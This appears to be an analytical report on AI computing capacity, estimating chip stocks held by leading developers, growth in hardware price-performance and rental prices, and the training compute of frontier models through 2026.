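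Estimates of electricity use are not independent evidence of chip sales when they are calculated from sales estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* multiplies the estimated number of chips in the sales database by the rated power of each. It calculates that the chips would draw over 10 gigawatts (GW), and that servers, cooling and other equipment would roughly double that. Any error in the sales estimate carries over to the power estimate.

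Forecasts of power capacity are also little help in estimating how many chips are running today. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports on an International Energy Agency study of 93 large AI sites with about 50 GW of projected capacity.

### OpenAI's power figures

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which is better evidence. That capacity was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that each year's new capacity contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia had sold a few months earlier. It then calculates the number of chips by dividing the power capacity by the power that each type of chip and its server use.

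The estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Part of the uncertainty is whether OpenAI's power figures include cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that they do, in which case the same power would run fewer chips.

A second estimate starts from press reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the year-end spending rate and divides it by the rental price of a chip-hour. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, within 6% of the power estimate. Because the two methods rely on different inputs, their agreement is good evidence that the estimated level is about right.

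The two methods' growth estimates are much further apart. For the end of 2024, the power method gives 384,000 H100-equivalents and the spending method gives 506,000, so OpenAI's capacity grew by a factor of 4.5 in 2025 by the power method and 3.2 by the spending method. Epoch AI trusts the power method more because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity at the end of each year, while the spending method requires inferring a year-end rate from annual totals. That seems right, but the one-year growth rate is still much less certain than the level at the end of 2025.

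### Capacity of the leading developers

Epoch AI publishes similar estimates for the other leading developers, using whatever evidence it can find. The estimates cover the capacity each developer uses, including rented chips.

| Developer, end of 2025 | Main evidence | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own power figures | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
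| Google DeepMind | Google's chips and an estimate of DeepMind's share | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Power figure in a leaked OpenAI memo | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips and an estimate of the lab's share | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |

SpaceXAI, the fifth developer that Epoch AI tracks, had reached 200,000 H100-equivalents at its Colossus 1 data centre alone by February 2025.

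The intervals overlap so much that the order is uncertain. DeepMind could easily have had more computing capacity than OpenAI.

The estimate for Anthropic relies on a claim by its competitor OpenAI, which told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Both could be true if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it, since Amazon's and Google's chips are cheaper than Nvidia's. The two Amazon campuses give some support to the 1.4 GW figure, because they would have supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, not counting the Nvidia chips and TPUs it also rented.

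Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's computing capacity from Google's. It thinks Google owned 5.0 million H100-equivalents and that 3.4 million of them were running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI computing served its cloud business, which is the only one of these figures that comes from Google. Epoch AI then guesses that DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall.

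### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI counts a chip as sold when its maker delivers it, but the buyer still has to install it and connect it to power. Epoch AI assumes that this takes between half a quarter and two quarters. Because sales are growing so fast, even a short delay leaves many chips idle. If the stock grows by a factor of g a year and the delay is L years, the share that is running is:

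share running = g^(−L)

If the total computing capacity of chips sold grows by a factor of 3.3 a year and chips are installed one quarter after they are sold, the share of that capacity installed is 3.3^(−0.25), or 74%. With a delay of two quarters, the share is 55%. Epoch AI's central estimates of this share for the end of 2025 are 69% for Google and 74% for Meta.

A constant delay between selling chips and running them does not affect the growth rate. But if the delay had lengthened from one quarter to two over a single year, running capacity would have grown about 2.4 times while the stock of chips sold grew 3.3 times, and the sales data would not show the difference. The delay could well lengthen, since Morales describes power grids as a tighter bottleneck than chips.

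Chips also wear out or become too old to be worth running, and Epoch AI does not subtract those that do from its total. This matters little for now, because chips from 2022 and 2023 made up less than a tenth of all the computing power sold by September 2025.

### Peak speed and useful output

H100-equivalents measure rated speed, but chips with the same rating can do very different amounts of work. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, yet each counts as one H100-equivalent. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200, and both count as 2.53 H100-equivalents.

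Memory matters a great deal for inference (running a trained model), especially for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. An agent goes back to the same long history at every step, so the system stores intermediate results instead of recomputing them. According to SemiAnalysis, these results can fill the chips' fast memory, and the system then has to move data efficiently between chips and slower kinds of memory. Faster arithmetic does little to relieve this bottleneck.

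Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to capture these differences. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory and the communication between them as well as on FLOP per second. The following week, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with the chip sales data and found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Each unit of rated speed could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

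A forecast of how much work AI agents could do would badly underestimate the growth if it counted H100-equivalents. For training, the 2.6 figure is more relevant than the 4.6, because the index behind the 4.6 measures how well chips run trained models. The 4.6 is also less certain, because it covers one year and depends on how that new index weighs memory and communication, while the 2.6 needs only chip counts and rated speeds.

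## Hardware price-performance: a clear direction and a rate that depends on definition

Computing speed per dollar rises every year in every published series. Estimates of the growth rate range from about 30% to nearly 70% a year, mostly because definitions of speed and price differ. Epoch AI's latest estimate is 49% a year since 2023.

### Epoch AI's formula

Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides it by what the buyers paid for them:

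price-performance = Σ (performance of chip i × units sold of chip i) ÷ Σ (price of chip i × units sold of chip i)

The calculations cover 24 chips and give more weight to those that buyers spend more on. The performance measure differs slightly from the 8-bit speed used to calculate H100-equivalents. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long gives the same score.

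The published table gives each chip's performance per dollar, with an H100 at its 2025 price as 1, and the total spending on it. Multiplying the two gives the performance bought. For the fourth quarter of 2025 the sum looks like this (GB200 and GB300 are Blackwell chips that Nvidia sells together with its own processors):

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Spending ($bn) | Performance bought |
|---|---|---|---|
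| H100/H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.3 |
| GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.9 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.6 |
| Other | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.8 |
| Total | | 60.12 | 139.8 |

The average dollar bought 2.32 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100 (139.8 divided by 60.12). In the first quarter of 2023, the ratio was 0.92.

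That is a 2.5-fold rise in two and three-quarter years, or 40% a year. Epoch AI gets 49% because it fits a trend through all twelve quarters instead of comparing the first and last. Its 90% interval is 36 to 66%. Epoch AI calculates the interval by resampling the data, so it does not cover errors that affect the whole series, such as a wrong assumption about the price of the H100.

### Flat until mid-2024, then doubling

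The two calculations disagree because growth was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year.

In the second quarter of 2024, 70% of spending still went to the H100 and H200. When most buyers choose the same chip, average price-performance can improve only if that chip's price falls. Blackwell chips' share of spending then rose from 20% in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later.

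The H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China, also held the average down. It offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and accounted for a tenth of all spending in the third quarter of 2024. Without it, that quarter's average would have been 8% higher. By the end of 2025 it had dropped out of the sales figures, which raised the average without any chip improving.

With the switch to Blackwell mostly complete, price-performance rose by less than 3% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. It may well stay nearly flat until buyers move to Nvidia's next generation, so 49% is a poor forecast for any single year.

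The rate of about 49% a year fits better as a long-run average. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016. Over nine years, that also works out to about 49% a year, although a comparison of two chips is weak evidence.

### Why other estimates differ

Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024), also from Epoch AI, gives the lowest of the main estimates. That series follows leading GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip Nvidia makes) from one release to the next. Epoch AI calculated the price per GPU by dividing the release price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight. The 2026 series instead uses the price of the chip alone, estimated from reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of orders.

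A release-based series jumps as soon as a better chip comes out, while the 2026 series rises only as buyers switch to that chip. Over several generations the two should grow at similar rates, so the choice between them matters most over short periods. Timing probably explains more of the gap, because Rahman's estimate came out in October 2024, the same quarter in which Blackwell sales first appear in Epoch AI's data.

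Other studies put the rate at about 41%. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites work by Hobbhahn and colleagues, who found that the price-performance of GPUs used in machine learning doubled about every two years. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years and release prices every 5.03 years. Together those imply a doubling time for price-performance of

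1 ÷ (1/1.43 − 1/5.03) = 2.0 years

The measured rate depends heavily on the number format. For 32-bit arithmetic, Del Sozzo and colleagues found a doubling time of 1.67 years, which implies a gain of only 32% a year per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* also uses the 32-bit format, although modern AI training mostly runs on shorter, faster formats.

*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) tests the effect of shorter formats by fitting the same GPU data twice. The cost of a unit of 16-bit speed falls 30% a year. If each chip instead gets credit for the shortest format it supports, the cost falls 41% a year. (A 30% fall in cost is a 43% gain in performance per dollar, because 1 ÷ 0.7 is 1.43, so this is not the same 30% as Rahman's.)

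Del Sozzo and colleagues object to mixing number formats in one trend. Numbers with fewer bits are useful for fewer calculations. Formats also can't keep getting shorter for long, because chips already support 4-bit arithmetic, which leaves only two more halvings, down to 1 bit.

Epoch AI's scoring by bit length removes most of this problem, but not for the GB300. The GB200 and GB300 have the same rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, yet the GB300 scores a third higher per dollar. The difference must come from the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic, which helps only with work that tolerates such low precision.

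The assumed fall in the H100's price, here from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, matters about as much. The January version of Epoch AI's sales table lists $25,000 throughout. Refitting the twelve quarters shows how far these choices move the result:

| Change to Epoch AI's 2026 method | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Current dollars instead of constant 2025 dollars | 45% |
| GB300 counted at the GB200's performance per dollar | 43% |
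| H100 price held at $26,000 | 43% |
| Both of the last two changes | 37% |

Each alternative is defensible, and 37% is barely inside Epoch AI's interval. A range of 35 to 50% a year seems fair for price-performance gains from chips alone. Anyone who quotes a higher rate is probably counting the switch to number formats with fewer bits as hardware progress.

### What the chip price leaves out

Memory has improved more slowly than peak speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size and bandwidth of GPU memory doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Given their figure for prices, both improved by roughly 7% a year per dollar. A task that spends most of its time waiting for memory has therefore become cheaper much more slowly than the headline rate implies. Better links between chips can partly make up for this, as they did in the past year, when the capacity to run AI agents grew faster than rated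 speed.

Google's and Amazon's chips look unusually cheap in the table because Epoch AI prices them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its large margin. This is the right price for working out what Google gets for its money, but an outside customer would pay more. Leaving out the TPU v6e and Trainium2 lowers the average for the fourth quarter of 2025 only slightly, from 2.32 to 2.18, because the two chips made up only 5% of spending.

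Servers and networking can cost as much as the chips. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) uses a British retailer's quote of $600,000 for a system with eight B200s, or $75,000 per chip. *To Store or To Regenerate?* prices the B200 itself at $40,000.

Running costs add to the purchase price. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) models an eight-GPU server that costs $285,000, plus 18% for networking and storage. Spread over five years, with interest, operations and hosting, this comes to $2.40 for each hour a GPU is busy, assuming the GPUs are busy 70% of the time. The server accounts for about 62% of that. Electricity costs up to another 19 cents per GPU for each hour the server runs at full power.

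These costs do not always rise and fall with chip prices, so leaving them out can also distort the growth rate. In early 2026, server makers responded to a jump in memory prices by raising their own prices much more than their costs had risen, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. A series based on one fixed price per chip would not include that increase.

### Rental prices

Developers rent much of their computing power, so rental prices are another measure of how much a dollar buys. If new chips deliver 49% more computing power per dollar each year, owners of old chips should have to cut their rental prices by about a third a year to compete.

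H100 rental prices fell for a while. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, reports that an index of these prices dropped from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, an annualized decline of 29%.

Rents then began to rise. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The chip had not changed, so a dollar of rent bought 28% less computing than five months earlier. Some customers were renewing at the same rate they had signed two or three years before. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, describes rents and the prices AI companies charge users as moving in opposite directions during 2026.

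The level of rental prices is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that October figure with a median advertised rate of $3.53. SemiAnalysis says advertised rates mislead because most customers negotiate contracts of six months or more in private, and providers change their posted prices only occasionally. Its index is based on a survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, although SemiAnalysis also arranges some deals.

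Rents rose because demand exceeded supply, so the increase is weak evidence against progress in hardware. But it matters for forecasting how much training a budget will buy. A developer that rented H100s in March 2026 got less for its money than it would have the previous autumn, regardless of the trend in chip prices.

### Checking spending against capacity

The estimates for spending, price-performance and new capacity should fit together:

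new computing power = capex × share of capex spent on chips × performance per dollar of chips

If the share of capex spent on chips is constant, growth in the computing power purchased equals growth in capex multiplied by growth in price-performance. Epoch AI found that hyperscaler capex grew about 1.7 times a year. Capex is in current dollars, so the matching growth rate for price-performance is the one not adjusted for inflation, 1.45 times a year. The product is 2.47, very close to the 2.5 times a year that Epoch AI reports for the computing power of chips sold since 2024.

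The match is weaker evidence than it looks because price-performance and new capacity both come from Epoch AI's chip sales database, and only the capex figure comes from company accounts. If the database overstated sales of the newest chips, both of its figures would probably be too high. In effect, the check tests whether estimated spending on chips has grown as fast as audited capex.

Between 2024 and 2025, spending on chips in Epoch AI's table rose 63% after inflation, or about 67% in current dollars, close to the 70% trend in capex.

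The formula with a constant share fits the longer record badly. From the second quarter of 2023, when the capex series begins, to the end of 2025, spending on chips grew about 2.3 times a year. The performance sold grew about 3.4 times a year, while the formula would have predicted 2.5. Chip purchases grew much faster than the hyperscalers' budgets, partly because chips took a larger share of those budgets and perhaps also because other companies bought more. The formula's earlier close match comes from combining two growth rates that start in 2023 with a third that starts in 2024.

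The match is rougher when all the figures cover the same years. Chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, or about 86% more in current dollars. Multiplying 1.86 by capex growth of 1.7 gives a predicted 3.2-fold increase in newly installed computing power. Epoch AI estimates that it grew by a factor of 2.7. Some of the gap comes from the units, because Epoch AI's estimate is in H100-equivalents, which don't count the GB300's 4-bit speed. Counting the GB300 at the GB200's rate lowers the prediction to 2.9.

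The share of capex spent on chips has fallen since then, at least for Nvidia. According to Chen's figures, Nvidia's revenue from hyperscale customers fell by about a fifth relative to their capex in the three quarters to mid-2026. If spending on all chips fell that much relative to capex over a year, new capacity would grow by a factor of about 2.0 instead of 2.5, even if capex and price-performance both stayed on trend.

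## Training compute of frontier models: a strong long trend and weak recent data

Developers divide their computing capacity among serving customers, running experiments and doing the final training runs of new models. Estimates of the compute used in final training runs go back more than a decade and provide strong evidence that it grew 4 to 5 times a year over that period. The newest models are the hardest to measure because most leading developers no longer publish the details needed for these estimates.

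### Three ways to estimate a training run

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can. In a standard language model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes twice as much again, so training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, which has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

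6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so the formula needs their active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give a figure 18 times as high.

When a developer describes its hardware instead, the estimate is chips × time × peak speed × utilisation. OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 picture-completion model ImageGPT, took "roughly 2500 V100-days", or the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day. It gave neither the number format nor the utilisation. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, in which a V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP per second, and utilisation of 30%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

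2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilisation the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22, which is not a big difference. A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. For MedBERT, a medical model that ran on a single V100 for a week, Epoch AI thinks the missing details about the arithmetic could change the estimate by a factor of 4.

The same method can be applied to GPT-4. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, cites leaked data that put the training run at around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Running at their full rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second for that long, the chips would have performed about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 therefore implies utilisation of about a third, which is typical of large runs.

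The third method infers compute from benchmark scores, and Epoch AI uses it when it knows little about either the model's design or the hardware.

Epoch AI gives each estimate a confidence band based on which details are missing. If the developer reports everything, or everything except utilisation, the estimate is "confident" (within a factor of 3). An unknown number format can lower it to "likely" (within a factor of 10). If Epoch AI has to guess plausible values for the number of chips and the running time, the estimate is "speculative" (within a factor of 31).

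Even a perfect count of operations would be ambiguous, because Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can double its training compute without using more chips or time. If the whole industry made that switch once in six years, it would inflate the measured annual growth factor by about 12%.

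### Growth estimates since 2018

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, published the first widely quoted growth rate in *AI and Compute* (2018). They found that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, an 11.5-fold increase each year. In their data, AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition model.

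That result depended heavily on AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI puts AlexNet at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, so a 300,000-fold increase would put AlphaGo Zero at 1.4 × 10^23. But the same table lists AlphaGo Zero at only 6.5 × 10^20, about 200 times less, which implies growth of 4.2 times a year between the two systems. The lower entry may leave out the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself, which took most of its compute. There are reasonable arguments for and against counting them, and the choice changes the growth rate by a factor of nearly three.

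Sevilla and colleagues' *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) used a much broader sample of 98 notable models released since 2010. Training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year across the whole sample, but by a factor of only 2.3 a year among large-scale models after 2016.

Epoch AI's sample had grown from 98 models to 333 by its 2024 study, but the growth rate for notable models barely changed, from 4.4 to 4.1 times a year. This is the best evidence that the long trend is real, because a fluke in the first 98 models would probably have disappeared in the larger sample.

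The rate for frontier models was less stable. The 2022 study called a model large-scale if its compute was well above the average for models released around the same time (by 0.76 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale). The 2024 study switched to the ten largest models at any given date. In the same 2024 data, compute grew 3.7 times a year under the old definition and 5.3 times a year under the new one.

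| Models included | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2022 study | 2010 to 2022 | 4.4× |
| Notable models, 2024 study | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× |
| Large-scale models, old definition, 2022 study | 2016 to 2022 | 2.3× |
| Large-scale models, old definition, 2024 data | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7× |
| Top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× |
| Top ten without two AlphaGo systems, gradual slowdown | After about 2018 | 4.2× |
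| Top ten without two AlphaGo systems, sudden jump allowed | After about 2018 | 4.8× |
| OpenAI's flagship GPT models only | Five models | 10.9× |

The last row is a warning about small samples. Its 90% interval runs from 4.0 to 62.6.

Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, though the slowdown could have begun at any time between late 2016 and the summer of 2019. Researchers may have been using far less computing power than they could get, which let them scale up quickly until runs reached about 10^22 FLOP and began to need large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation.

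The study's trend is probably no longer sensitive to AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, because Epoch AI's table now lists both at less than 10^21 FLOP, well below a Google translation model from the year before.

Besides GPT-4's training compute, Epoch AI tried to predict that of Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, by extrapolating from GPT-3. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year would give between 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, falls within that range, but this estimate is also uncertain because Epoch AI inferred it partly from the model's benchmark scores.

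Epoch AI's current headline growth rate of 5 times a year applies to frontier language models since 2020. For all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI gives 4.4 in one place and 4.7 in another, but the difference matters little. The trend explains about 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute among those models, because models released at the same time vary enormously. For example, Google DeepMind's weather model FGN, from June 2025, took 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP, while xAI's Grok 4, released the next month, took about 50,000 times as much.

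### Nine good estimates out of 33

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It rated only nine of the estimates "high-precision", while 14 were "low-precision" and ten "speculative". For eight of the speculative ones it gave no number, but inferred from the models' quality and the developers' resources that they were above the threshold. Epoch AI could not tell whether another 22 models belonged on the list.

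None of the nine came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Meta and xAI had two each, and the others came from Nvidia, Inflection, ByteDance, Huawei and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Only Inflection's figure came from the company's own announcement. Meta's second model, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training, so the estimate for it was preliminary.

Even the high-precision estimates differ a little between sources. Grok 3 appears at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP on this list and at 3.5 × 10^26 in Epoch AI's larger table of notable models. The gap is much wider for GPT-4.5, a low-precision entry, which appears at 6.4 × 10^25 on the list and 2.1 × 10^26 in the table. That difference alone changes the estimated growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5, which is 3.9 times a year with the higher figure and 3.1 with the lower.

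The larger table leaves out any model without a compute estimate, so although it runs to September 2025, it omits GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best-known models of that year. Its two largest entries are both from xAI. If OpenAI or Google trained a larger model without disclosing it, the trend would not include it.

Models with downloadable weights are easier to measure because anyone can count their parameters, but most of them are small. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* found that almost half of the models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP had downloadable weights, and that most of those used less than 10^24 FLOP.

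Measurement of training compute now depends so heavily on Epoch AI's estimates that forecasters use them to settle bets. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* asks whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Developers' statements take precedence, but without them Epoch AI's estimate decides the answer. Forecasters therefore have to predict what Epoch AI will infer as well as what developers will do.

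OpenAI and Anthropic have recently become more open about pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. These figures can't easily be converted into training compute. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. More compute would lower the loss, but so would better algorithms or data, and the loss curve alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

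### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are the main evidence for seven of the 33 estimates, including those for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute that corresponds on each curve to the score of the model with undisclosed compute, and takes the median.

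To test the method, Epoch AI held out models with known compute and estimated their compute as if it were undisclosed. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. One of the worst put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when it actually took 1.0 × 10^24. The average error is respectable for such a crude method, but Epoch AI could test it only on models from developers that disclose their compute, and it may do worse on models from those that don't.

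These estimates are misleading when used to study how compute affects capability, because they already assume that compute alone explains it. Suppose a laboratory invents a training method that needs only a third of the compute for the same score. The curves don't account for the invention, so they overestimate the new model's compute by a factor of three. On a chart of scores against estimated compute, the model then sits exactly where an older model with three times the compute would, and the improvement in method looks like an effect of compute.

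The same error can exaggerate the growth of compute. If developers become more efficient every year and the curves stay fixed, the compute estimates for each new generation of models will be too high by a growing factor. To guard against this, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, and it declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out too late for the curves. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering and can score well for reasons unrelated to the size of their training run.

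The benchmark method makes the opposite error with an inefficient model and underestimates its compute. GPT-4.5 is a likely case. The method gave it less than a third of the compute listed in Epoch AI's larger table, as one would expect for a big model with the scores of a smaller one. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when it came out, and Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought it was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

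### The largest runs of 2026

The best figure for a 2026 run is secondhand. Parekh's *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (2026), a newsletter post, repeats a *New York Times* count that GPT-6 Astra took nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations to train, about fifty million times as many as GPT-1. The newspaper puts GPT-1 at 18 quintillion, which implies roughly 9 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-1 figure matches the one in Epoch AI's table, so the *Times* probably drew on Epoch AI's estimates or methods for the rest. Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run.

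OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given one relevant detail. According to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), a report on a Chinese gaming site, he said that OpenAI trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. Each can do about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A run of 90 days at 40% utilisation would therefore come to:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 = 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP

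The result is close to the newspaper's figure, but the 90 days of training and 40% utilisation are guesses. With 60 to 120 days and 30 to 50% utilisation, the range is 4 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and 8-bit training could double the upper end. The two figures may also not be independent, since the *Times* could have based its figure on the same statement. GPT-6 probably took around 10^27 FLOP, give or take a factor of 3.

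机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by a Chinese AI news outlet, reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that pushed the frontier. Many took much less, he said. According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later said that this limit includes post-training.

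A limit stated by the company is more useful than an outsider's point estimate, especially since laws in California and New York use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model. Outside estimates can be far off. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov had used Anthropic's prices and likely hardware to estimate about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for its Opus 4 models. After the announcement, he cut that estimate by a factor of about 4.

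"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Anthropic's largest models could well be among them. *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong discussion, includes a calculation for a model the size of Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026. If the best ratio is 120 tokens per parameter, a model with 1.2 trillion active parameters should learn from 144 trillion tokens:

6 × 1.2 × 10^12 × 1.44 × 10^14 = 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP

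This shows only that Mythos may have been large enough to make good use of 10^27 FLOP. Nesov used 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a working figure for Fable 5, which came out two months later and had the same pre-training loss. Both numbers depend on guesses about the models' sizes.

If GPT-6 took 9 × 10^26 FLOP, the record for training compute has grown more slowly than the headline rate of 4 to 5 times a year. At that rate, it would have risen from GPT-3's level to between 1.9 × 10^27 and 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, when GPT-6 was new. On that estimate for GPT-6, the record grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and by only about 1.7 a year from Grok 4 to GPT-6.

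It is too early to conclude that growth has slowed. GPT-3 was unusually large for 2020, so any growth rate measured from it will be on the low side. The more recent rate covers only 14 months and depends on uncertain compute estimates for two models, Grok 4 and GPT-6. If each estimate could be off by a factor of 2, growth between them could have been anywhere from 0.5 to 5.4 times a year, a range that includes the old trend. The data up to 2024 support a rate of 4 to 5 times a year. For later years, the figure of 5 times a year is largely an extrapolation, with a few checks.

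### Clusters and longer runs

The size of the largest data centres provides one such check. Their record capacity has been growing about 3.3 times a year, and Epoch AI found that frontier language models have been training for 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. If developers always filled the largest site with one run at constant utilisation, training compute would grow by:

3.3 × 1.4 = 4.6 times a year

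That is well within Epoch AI's interval of 4 to 6, but the periods don't match. *Largest AI Data Center* measures growth from August 2024 to April 2028, so much of the 3.3 comes from buildings that did not exist yet. The product shows that growth near the old rate is physically possible for a while longer, but not whether developers are keeping it up.

A data center's capacity limits how much compute a training run there can use. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site at the end of 2025 could do that many runs in a month. Twenty such runs a month for three months would use about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, two and a half times the training compute of Grok 4. Lee expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be capable of more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, which would raise the limit about elevenfold in two years.

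GPT-6's training run seems to have been well below the largest run possible by the time the model came out. It used 100,000 chips, equal to about 250,000 H100s, while Colossus 2 had 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2026. The comparison is a bit unfair because the run must have started months earlier, when the largest sites were smaller, and because OpenAI does not own Colossus 2. Still, it suggests that developers could have trained a larger model if they had wanted to use their chips that way.

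Longer runs can't contribute to growth forever. Chips and algorithms keep improving while a run is under way, so past some length a developer would do better to start later with newer technology. Epoch AI estimates that length at about nine months, with a range of roughly 6 to 14. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach it around May 2027, but possibly as early as 2025 or as late as 2029.

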